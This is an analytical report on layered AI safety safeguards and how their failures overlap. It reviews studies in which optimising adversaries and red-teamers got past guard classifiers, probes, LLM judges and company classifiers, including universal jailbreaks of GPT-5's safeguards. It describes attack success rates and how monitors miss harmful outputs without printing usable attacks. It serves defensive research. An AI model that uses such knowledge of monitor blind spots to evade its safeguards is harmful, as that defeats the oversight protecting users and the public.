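Correlations between pairs of layers can't replace measuring how often all the layers fail together. Suppose requests come in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D. One layer fails on A and B, another on A and C, and the third on A and D. Each layer fails half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time, so every pair has a correlation of zero. But all three fail on every request of kind A, which is a quarter of the total, while multiplying their failure rates gives an eighth.

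### The dispute over defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Researchers disagree about how much safety it can provide, and much of the disagreement is about how the safeguards' failures overlap.

Some work derives extremely low failure rates by combining several checks. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol have a language model write a response and several copies of a checking model vote on it. If too few checkers approve, the first model writes a new response and the checkers vote again. They tried this on a maths problem where the user insists on a wrong answer, and on a customer-service chatbot that has to keep a password secret.

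Watts and Sokol's simpler calculation uses one average approval rate for good responses and one for bad ones. It projects that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 50 times the resources of an unchecked response on the maths task, and 41 times on the password task. They say this overstates safety, because checkers are more likely to approve the more convincing bad responses. Differences in difficulty between requests cause the same problem. Their more cautious calculation gives each sampled response its own approval rate, which raises those figures to 109 and 160 times.

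They then tested the system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 responses for each task. On the maths task, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, close to the two calculations' predictions of 15.5% and 17.2%. On the password task, 3.2% were unsafe, between the predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%. (The paper says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but the simpler calculation gives these predictions only if three were enough.) The tests support the calculations at failure rates of a few per cent, which is more than ten orders of magnitude higher than one in a trillion.

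Watts and Sokol state that their proof holds only if the response that checkers are most likely to approve is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is so large. Suppose one response in a million leaks the password in a way that every checker accepts. No number of checkers could then bring the failure rate below about one in a million, and the 50 responses that Watts and Sokol sampled for the password task would almost certainly not include the leak.

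Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, are more pessimistic about stacking safety techniques. They consider ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

To judge where real techniques fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven methods for aligning AI systems (getting them to behave as intended) against seven conditions that might make a method fail. They judged that six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways. The three methods that are cheapest to use with current models all train a model on feedback or labels from people or other models, and they shared almost all of their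 weaknesses. Other pairs of methods overlapped much less. For example, having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge had mostly different weaknesses from editing a model's internal representations.

The comparison rests on the researchers' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It also covers ways of training and designing models, not filters. Knowing that two methods share a weakness isn't enough to estimate how often they would fail together. A condition that raises both failure rates from 1% to 2% produces a tiny covariance, while one that raises both from 1% to 90% could account for nearly all joint failures, but the table of shared weaknesses doesn't distinguish between them.

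Alotaibi and Ahmed reply to the general worry that correlation doesn't make a second layer pointless. Adding one reduces the rate of harmful outputs by

p₁ × (1 − P(layer 2 fails | layer 1 fails))

which is above zero whenever the second layer blocks anything that the first lets through. In the invented service, the filter stops 69 of the 109 failures. Multiplication would credit it with stopping 103. The filter is still worth having, even though the developer would be wrong to claim that it stops nearly everything.

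This reply is correct as long as adding the second layer doesn't change the first, for example by leading the developer to rely on the filter and put less effort into training the model to refuse. It also ignores the additional harmless requests that each extra layer can block. In the illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of harmless requests. A layer whose failures overlap heavily with those of the existing layers may stop too little additional harm to justify blocking more harmless requests.

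The disagreement matters in practice when a developer chooses the next layer. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different situations, even if they fail more often. The invented service shows how this can be right. Adding the second filter described above, which has a benchmark miss rate of 5.8%, would reduce the number of harmful outputs from 40 to 16. Adding a filter that misses 30% of harmful answers, however difficult the request, would reduce it to 12.

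## Measured overlap between safeguards

A few teams have measured how the failures of real safeguards overlap. Some compared several safeguards around one model, or several checks on the same actions, which helps a developer decide whether to add a second filter. Others recorded how both the model and the filter handled each request, which is necessary for estimating how often the filter misses its own model's harmful outputs.

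### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main tests on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with fairly weak refusal training. One of their seven safeguards is a guard classifier, a language model trained to judge both requests and responses. Two filters check the request for improbable text and unusual tokens, and two probes read the model's activations. The other two change the model's behavior. A system prompt encourages it to refuse, and an "aggregator" runs it on several altered copies of the request and returns an answer consistent with the majority.

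For each of 100 harmful behaviours, an optimising adversary searched for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and still make the model give a harmful answer. The researchers ran each search three times from different random starting points.

Two safeguards can fail together in more than one sense, so Alotaibi and Ahmed defined three quantities.

| Quantity | What the adversary attacks | What the researchers compare |
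|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Each safeguard separately, with different prompts | The behaviours on which it succeeded |
| Shared misses | Nothing new, because every safeguard receives the same finished prompts | The prompts that led to a harmful answer |
| Stack residual | All the safeguards together | How often it succeeded |

None of these can substitute for another. If an adversary can beat safeguards A and B on the same 50 behaviours, the safeguards' shared vulnerability is complete. But if each safeguard blocks every prompt that beat the other, they have no shared misses. An adversary who attacks both at once might find new prompts that beat both, or none. The two-layer formula from the previous section applies only to shared misses, because it requires both layers to receive the same input.

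### Two runs with no safeguard

With no safeguard in place, the adversary succeeded on 74% of the behaviours. Separate runs without a safeguard tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.620 between two runs. This correlation arises largely because some behaviours are easier to elicit from the model than others. It can't come from filters sharing a weakness, because no filter was present. A developer can learn about two safeguards from their correlation only if it exceeds this baseline.

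None of the 15 pairs without the guard classifier clearly exceeded the baseline correlation in shared vulnerability, which was 0.620. Their correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and five were above the baseline by at most 0.026. That margin is small given that the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. When the researchers replaced the automatic grader's labels with a person's wherever they had them, the baseline fell to 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

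They then adjusted for difficulty, measured by how often the adversary succeeded on each behaviour with no safeguard. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the original correlation. A second method, which calculated the correlation that difficulty alone would produce, gave a share of 83%.

Two safeguards can also appear to miss the same prompts simply because neither blocks anything. In the test of shared misses, the researchers ran every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from all the searches. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so each had a correlation of 1.000 with the other and with the unguarded model. Two more safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unguarded model in any such comparison.

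The guard classifier was the exception, blocking 786 of the 800 prompts. Its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero because it almost never failed.

### Attacking the whole stack

The adversary succeeded on 2.3% of behaviours against all seven safeguards together, only slightly less than the 3% against the guard classifier alone. Against the other six combined, it succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted 14%.

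A more careful estimate counts the behaviours on which the adversary beat each safeguard separately. This gave 47%, which is closer but still too low. It was also 7 to 9 percentage points too low for each of four pairs of safeguards that the researchers stacked and attacked. They repeated the six-safeguard test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more often, and measured a success rate of 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. When the guard classifier was included, successes on both models were too rare to show a difference.

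Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the assembled safeguards, but luck in the search could explain much of it. A run with no safeguard succeeds on 74% of behaviours, but by the two-layer formula, two such runs would both succeed on only about 67%, because each run misses some prompts that would have worked. Requiring two separate searches to succeed therefore lowers the estimate even when the safeguards do nothing. For example, neither of the two probes blocked any of the prompts that the adversary had prepared for it. Their combined estimate was 67%, but the adversary succeeded on 75% of behaviours when it attacked them together.

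The safeguards certainly interacted on harmless requests. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. Without safeguards, the model refused 8. Whatever caused the gap on harmful requests, testing safeguards one at a time made the system look safer and more useful than it was.

### A different adversary

The success rate against the guard classifier also depended on the adversary. The first optimising adversary succeeded on 74% of behaviours with no safeguard and 3% with the guard classifier. A second, which used a different method and evaluated about a thirtieth as many prompts, succeeded on 22% with no safeguard and 19% with the classifier.

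Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts failed against the guard classifier. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the classifier made little difference to this adversary. The system prompt that encourages refusal was useless against the first adversary but worked best against the second, which succeeded 7% of the time. Neither 3% nor 19% is an own-failure miss rate, because the adversary chose new prompts for each safeguard.

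The study covers only two small, old models and single messages. Its method also works only if safeguards fail fairly often. On Llama-2, where the adversary succeeded on about 15% of behaviours, the three baseline correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which made them too unstable to use for comparison. A developer whose model and filter rarely fail would have the same problem.

### Rules and language-model judges

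Yang tested five checks that run before an AI agent carries out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test contained 560 actions that a check should block, drawn from three collections of written examples. No adversary adapted the actions to get past the checks.

The two judges from the previous section each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. Both missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2% of the total, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The second judge therefore missed 49% of the actions that the first had missed. The rule layer missed 13.4% of all actions. The rule layer and one of these judges both missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. The rule layer missed 12% of the actions that this judge had missed, which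 is about its usual rate.

Yang expresses such results as an effective number of layers:

effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate.

| Pair | g | Joint miss rate | Calculation | Effective layers |
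|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% | 5.2% | 2.96 / 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Rule layer and a judge | 11.9% | 1.3% | 4.38 / 2.13 | 2.06 |

Adding a second judge to the first contributed about a third of an independent layer, while adding rules contributed a whole one. A value slightly above 2 means the two checks missed together slightly less often than independence predicts, which can easily happen by chance. For comparison, the invented service's model and filter, with failure rates of 1.09% and 5.8% and a joint failure rate of 0.40%, make about 1.5 effective layers.

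The lowest possible score depends on the layers' miss rates and is 1 only if those rates are equal. For the rule layer and the judge, the minimum is 1.06. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the actions. When the blocklist was paired with a judge, their miss rates were so unequal that the score could not have been lower than about 1.83. The measured scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore weak evidence that the two layers are almost independent.

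The result for rules is less certain than the one for judges because it is based on seven joint misses, which give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.6% for the joint rate. No pairing of the rule layer with a judge met the standard for independence that Yang had set in advance. Every check missed more than half of the 558 risky code snippets collected by another team. On those snippets, the rule layer's pairs with judges fell about midway between complete overlap and independence.

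Independence also doesn't guarantee usefulness. On one of the three collections, about cloud services and other areas that the rules didn't cover well, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 actions. Adding a pack of cloud rules reduced the layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with escalations counted as misses. But the pack caught nothing that had previously got past both the rules and any three of the judges. A developer who compared upgrades by their separate scores might have chosen this one even though it didn't improve the system as a whole.

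### Who catches an escalation

Besides allowing or blocking an action, the checks could escalate it to a human for review. The figures for the two pairs above count every escalation as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone reviews the action before it runs. The judge that Yang's records call GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions, more than any other check. Its miss rate was 1.4% when escalations are counted as catches and 9.8% when they are counted as misses.

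The choice of rule changed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time this judge looked better when escalations counted as catches. For instance, adding it to the other three judges caught 21 more actions under this generous rule, but it blocked only 13 of them and escalated the other eight. Its pairs with the other judges had 1.40 to 1.57 effective layers under the generous rule, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of judges from a single company. Under the strict rule, the ranges were 1.34 to 1.44 and 1.22 to 1.32, which removed about half of the apparent benefit of mixing companies.

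Yang later repeated the test with fixed versions of three judges. For one judge, the repeat used an older version from the same product line, which missed 4% of the actions, compared with 17% for the newer version. The effective number of layers barely changed. Under the strict rule, pairs of judges had 1.20 to 1.37 effective layers, and pairs that included the rule layer had 1.88 to 2.18. So the pattern of overlap may hold even when individual miss rates change, at least on the same test actions.

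These results measure overlap between two checks. They can't show how often a check misses its own agent's failures, because the actions were written as test cases, many with a language model's help, rather than taken from one particular agent's failures.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of whether models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, and more than 12,000 questions on each. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

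The researchers then estimated how much different features of a pair of models contributed to their agreement. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 points on the smaller one. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers knew only for the larger leaderboard, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, regardless of who built them. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points more often on the smaller one. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

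These agreement percentages can't be converted into joint miss rates. A filter can miss a harmful output only by passing it, so two filters that both miss it always agree. The relevant measure for filters is how often both miss the same output, which the agreement percentages exclude by design. Unrelated models could also make the same mistake on a question with one especially tempting wrong option.

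Another experiment by Kim and colleagues more closely resembles the case of a filter checking a model. They used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for marking another model's. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, and the effect tended to be greater for models from the judge's own company. This suggests that a checker misses more of the errors made by related models, though the experiment used exam questions rather than harmful content.

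Pairing judges from different companies didn't help much in Yang's test either. When a DeepSeek judge was paired with each of the four other judges, all from different companies, the pairs had 1.26 to 1.34 effective layers under the strict rule, about the same as pairs from a single company. Buying a second language-model filter from another supplier isn't by itself a reason to expect independence.

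### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

A refusal-trained model and its filter both turn down harmful requests, so a high refusal rate for the system doesn't reveal which of them did the work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to separate them. Their filter replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence whenever it blocked a request. They counted the answers that matched this sentence exactly, and used a language model to count refusals among the rest. The filter's share of refusals is then

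share = blocks by the filter / (blocks by the filter + refusals by the model)

They tested WildGuard around two open models that accept images as well as text, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the filter read | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the user sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
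| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed filter could face either of the first two situations. The 99% can arise only in a test where the filter is given the original request, because a filter that could decode the disguise wouldn't need the original. Evaluators can easily give the filter the original by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the original and disguised text in the same record without marking which one an attacker would send.

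Blocking a request adds protection only when the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer. In another test, WildGuard screened requests to Qwen3-VL-8B and blocked all 100 that were plainly worded. Without a filter, the model had given harmful answers to only three of these, so the other 97 blocks replaced one harmless response with another.

For this reason the filter's share of refusals isn't a miss rate, even when the evaluator has given the filter the right text. Suppose the invented service's filter reads requests and blocks 9,420 of the 10,000 harmful ones, and the model responds harmlessly to 540 of the 580 that get through. If all 540 are refusals, the filter's share is 9,420 / 9,960, or 95%, but the filter misses 40 of the 109 requests on which the model fails, or 37%. A filter that blocked only those 109 requests would have a share of about 1% and a miss rate of zero.

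Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing information by counting harmful answers with and without the filter, using two disguises on each of the two models. The unfiltered models gave 207 harmful answers to 400 disguised requests, and 148 remained when the filter read the requests as sent. The filter did not change the requests it passed, so it missed roughly 148 / 207, or 71%, of the models' failures. This figure is approximate because a model's answer can vary between runs.

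The same filter missed only 2% of the original requests. Multiplying that 2% by the models' failure rate of 52% would have predicted harmful answers to about 1% of the disguised requests, but the measured rate was 37%. This clearly illustrates the gap between a benchmark miss rate and an own-failure miss rate, but the requests were deliberately disguised, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary use.

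The gap was wider when the filter couldn't read the request. Without a filter, Pixtral-12B answered 60 of 100 harmful requests in images. It answered 59 with one text filter and 61 with another, but only 2 with a filter that also read images. Zhang and colleagues note that the text filters blocked none of 200 harmless image requests either. Training the text filters to recognise more kinds of harm wouldn't have helped, because the images never reached them.

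### Recording both outcomes

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, one of the two decision models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study of automatic judges, to screen requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. For 720 prompts labelled harmful, they recorded what Qwen2.5-1.5B did without a filter and what Jev would have done.

Without the filter, the model answered 527 of the 720 prompts. The filter blocked 698 and passed 22, of which the model answered 17. The filter passed 3.1% of all the prompts and 3.2% (17 / 527) of those the model would have answered. Although the prompts were labelled harmful, one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found six of them safe. If many of the 17 were also safe, the true miss rate would differ from 3.2%.

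The miss rate also differed widely between the two sources of prompts. Of the prompts that the model would have answered, the filter passed 2 of 349 from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 15 of 178 from XSTest, a set worded to resemble harmless requests. A service whose failures resemble the XSTest prompts would have a miss rate of 8.4%, more than twice the average.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a system in which Jev checked the model's response whenever Jev's score for the request was neither clearly high nor clearly low. Jev checked 36 responses to prompts labelled harmful and blocked 7, though some of the other 29 may have been harmless.

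A guarded system's final rate of unsafe responses reveals little about its filter, because models vary so much in how often they respond unsafely without one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models and found that the share of unsafe responses ranged from 0.2% to 62.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the questions, while a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data did so for 61.2%. If a filter reduced both rates to 1%, it would be missing 63% of the first model's unsafe responses but less than 2% of the second's.

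### When model and filter overlap

Three of these tests allow a direct comparison between the share of all harmful requests that a filter lets through and the share of the model's failures that it lets through. The guard classifier's figures come from the 800 shared prompts. It let through 14 of them and about 11 of the unguarded model's 588 harmful answers.

| Test | Model failed on | Filter passed, of all requests | Filter passed, of the model's failures |
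|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on disguised requests, Zhang and colleagues | 52% | 71% | 71% |
| Guard classifier around Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed | 74% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Jev around Qwen, Cognetti and Krishnamachari | 73% (answered) | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The last two columns nearly match in every row, but this is weak evidence for multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, because these tests could not have shown a large overlap. When a model fails on 73% of requests, its failures resemble the test set as a whole because they make up most of it. By the limits in the previous section, the share in the last column could have been at most about 1.4 times the share beside it in any of the three tests. The match also holds only for one fixed set of requests, as WildGuard's 2% on the original wording shows.

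Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on Llama-2 gives a different result. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts and let through the other 36%. Yet the harmful outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. Since the probe either blocks a prompt or leaves the model's answer unchanged, a correlation that high means it let through at least 93% of the prompts on which the model failed. Llama-2 would have resisted nearly all the prompts the probe blocked. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts but caught far more of the model's failures, so a developer who chose between the two by block rate would have chosen the wrong one.

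Llama-2 refuses most harmful requests, which makes it closer than Vicuna to the models that companies deploy. The overlap could be much larger for models that fail on one request in a thousand, and none of these studies tested such a model with its own filter in ordinary use.

None of the measurements establishes why safeguards fail together. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards around Vicuna, but for 48% under the second adversary and 34% around Llama-2. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how escalations are counted and which other checks are used to measure an action's difficulty. A developer can't treat the rest of the correlation as evidence of a shared blind spot, because an imperfect measure of difficulty doesn't capture all of its effect. The near-independence of rules and judges is also ambiguous. Different actions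 may be difficult for rules and for language models, or language models may share habits from similar training data that a list of rules can't have.

The matched comparison suggested earlier for filters and models of the same family could separate these explanations if it included a filter from each of two families. If filters share blind spots with models of their own family, each filter would miss more of its own family's model's failures than expected from how hard those failures are to detect and how weak the filter is in general.

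## What developers report and what a safety case needs

Most of the overlap studies tested small or open models with safeguards that the researchers had assembled themselves. Companies that run large AI services publish their own measurements, and some want to use them in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

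OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had introduced safety cases by November, and that it evaluates at each stage, from training to release, whether the combined protections are sufficient. Outsiders can check such a judgement only if they can see the measurements behind it.

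### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a set threshold. The developer supports this by arguing that the assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one path to harm, that the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk on that path low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The developer then breaks these claims into smaller ones that evidence can support.

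The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse and adds an input classifier and an output classifier that reads the request and response together. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and patches known weaknesses every day.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing harm. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them from the guarded assistant, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer then plots how many requests each red-teamer fulfilled against the hours they spent getting around the safeguards, and combines these curves into one. The combined curve measures the effort needed to get around the safeguards, but it doesn't give the share of harmful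 outputs that the filter misses.

### From effort to harm

An "uplift model" turns the hours into an estimate of harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average is over how long different people keep trying. Suppose a person makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take longer, by the time E(r) that the person needs to get around them. The model assumes that the same answers give the same chance of success, however long they took to obtain:

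chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

The numbers in this example are invented. A novice makes ten requests a day, and getting 200 of them past the safeguards takes 80 extra days, so 20 days of work takes 100. Without safeguards, the chance of success is 2% after 20 days and 15% after 100. A novice who gives up after 100 days therefore has a 2% chance with safeguards, instead of 15%. With ten such attempts a year, expected successes fall from 1.5 to 0.2. The model also subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant. If a novice working alone for 100 days has a 1% chance, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.1 expected successes a year.

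Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement, including the evidence that the test requests represent what real novices would ask. The model also treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak could help everybody at once. They therefore simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

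### Where the filter's miss rate enters

The filter's miss rate enters the uplift model through E(r), not as a separate term. An attacker needs more attempts when the filter misses less. In the invented service, an attempt at a hard request has a 4% chance of success, so getting a harmful answer takes 25 attempts on average. If the filter's miss rate on those answers fell from 40% to 20%, getting one would take 50 attempts on average.

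A developer can't calculate E(r) from the miss rate alone, because attackers reuse what works. An attacker who has to start afresh for each answer, and needs 25 attempts each time, will make 5,000 attempts to get 200 answers. Another attacker might spend 25 attempts finding a prompt that works for all 200 requests and then need almost no further effort.

In the main evaluation, red-teamers face the model's refusals and both classifiers together, so the result doesn't assume that the model and filter fail independently. The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would interrupt the red-teamers and make the results more volatile. Red-teamers learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds hours to their time. A second red team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer combines the two tests by adding time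 rather than multiplying failure rates. The total is accurate only if a real attacker would need about as long to recover from a ban as the second team did.

Hours of effort are a poor measure of harms that ordinary users encounter without trying to, such as bad advice about self-harm. A safety case for those harms would need the residual rate.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has mostly published results for whole systems under attack. It reports a 4.4% success rate for its first classifiers, which is a residual rate on an automated set of jailbreak attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the developers had held out these attempts and that some used strategies new to the classifiers. The earlier estimate of a 5% own-failure miss rate was possible only because Anthropic also published the success rate without classifiers, which few other results include.

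The company used a different measure for its later systems. Cunningham and colleagues tested the older pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier, and two cascades. The first cascade screened traffic with a small classifier instead of a probe. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which were attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They divided this count by the number of queries because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming.

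| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

As noted earlier, these discovery rates are not miss rates. They aren't residual rates either, because one vulnerability could let through eight harmful answers or thousands. The figure for the newest system also rests on a single vulnerability. If that system were as easy to beat as the oldest one, there would still be about a 15% chance that it accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two. The counts also leave out some successes outside the bounty programme, where expert red-teamers used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks (strategies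 that work across most target questions) for the two-stage cascade.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran their classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks the team had never used for training. The best single probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, where an attack succeeded if a grader judged the response harmful and the classifier never flagged it. If the 1.4% is a share of all the exchanges, it is a residual rate on this set, and the miss rate would be 2.8% if half the responses were harmful and 14% if a tenth were.

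The responses in this test probably did not come from the guarded model, because the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the paper's red-teaming campaigns targeted Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The researchers cut long exchanges to 20,000 tokens. They also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after part of the harmful answer had appeared, and they note that this may make the attack success rate look too low.

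Averaging the scores of the probe and a small external classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. This fits the earlier finding that rules and language-model judges overlap less than two judges do. But the correlation covers all the jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show how often both detectors missed the same harmful response. The team chose the weights for each average using the test data, which inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

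The false-alarm figures also need careful reading. The 0.38-point rise in refusals for the first classifiers comes from a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from that figure. But the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

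### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes recall figures for the two detectors it uses against biological misuse. A fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the response contains dangerous biological information and should be blocked. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent system card (2025) reports these results:

| Detector | Recall | Miss rate | Share of flags that were correct |
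|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier | 96.0% | 4.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 16.2% | 64.7% |

Both miss rates were measured on benchmarks. The 4.0% is how often the first classifier fails to recognise biology content, whether harmful or not. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content, then measured the miss rate on prompts and responses that resemble production traffic, using synthetic labels.

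The 16.2% figure comes from examples that biology experts labelled by hand. OpenAI chose hard ones, including borderline scientific content and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. It doesn't say which model wrote the responses. Because the set includes so many of the older monitor's misses, it probably makes the current monitor look worse than a typical sample of failures would.

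OpenAI used the same detectors when it released GPT-5 a few weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) repeats the recall figures and states that the company did no additional testing of the detectors for the new model. Retesting them on the old examples would have added no information, but recall may be different on GPT-5's own failures. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the overall approach to safety as similar to that of earlier models in the series, but that is no reason to assume a similar miss rate.

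OpenAI also reports how often the models fail without these detectors. GPT-5's main reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 4.3% of a set of risky prompts that resembled real traffic. OpenAI doesn't multiply these rates by the detectors' combined miss rate, and the result would mean little, because the model and the two detectors were each tested on a different set of examples and their errors may not be independent. If the detectors did miss independently, they would together miss 1 − (0.960 × 0.838), or 19.6%, and multiplying that by 7.9% gives 1.5%.

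The red-teaming results for GPT-5 are more useful because OpenAI checked its monitor against the model's own answers. Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours on the model and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a bioweapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. The own-failure miss rate was therefore 0 out of 3, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 63%. For a safety case like the one by Clymer and colleagues, the more relevant figure is that red-teamers got one practically useful answer per 127 hours or so of work with a prototype of the monitor switched on.

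Government testers showed that the true miss rate was not zero. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that defeated GPT-5's refusals, including one that also got past every other layer of safeguards. OpenAI was patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. OpenAI also noted that the institute had seen the monitors' reasoning and other private material, and that an attacker using the jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

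### Why they publish these figures

Both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks. In OpenAI's threat model, someone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so a single leaked answer matters less than a method that keeps working. This is a good reason to report the results of sustained attacks, but it doesn't apply to harms that one bad answer can cause.

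Publishing details can be dangerous. OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent is a summary of an internal report and leaves out information that could help attackers. Collecting the harmful outputs that a filter misses carries a similar risk. Clymer and colleagues discuss replacing hazardous questions with substitutes, but warn that red-teamers might find the answers elsewhere. A filter might also miss a different share of answers to these milder questions than to hazardous ones.

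Privacy agreements limit what a company can check afterwards. OpenAI has agreed not to retain model outputs for some API customers. It still screens those outputs for dangerous biology, but it can't later label a sample of the ones it passed.

Harmful outputs are rare, so companies look for them selectively. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes a sampling method called LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. This kind of search can find harmful outputs to test a filter on, but estimating the filter's miss rate in ordinary use would also require knowing how likely each example was to be selected.

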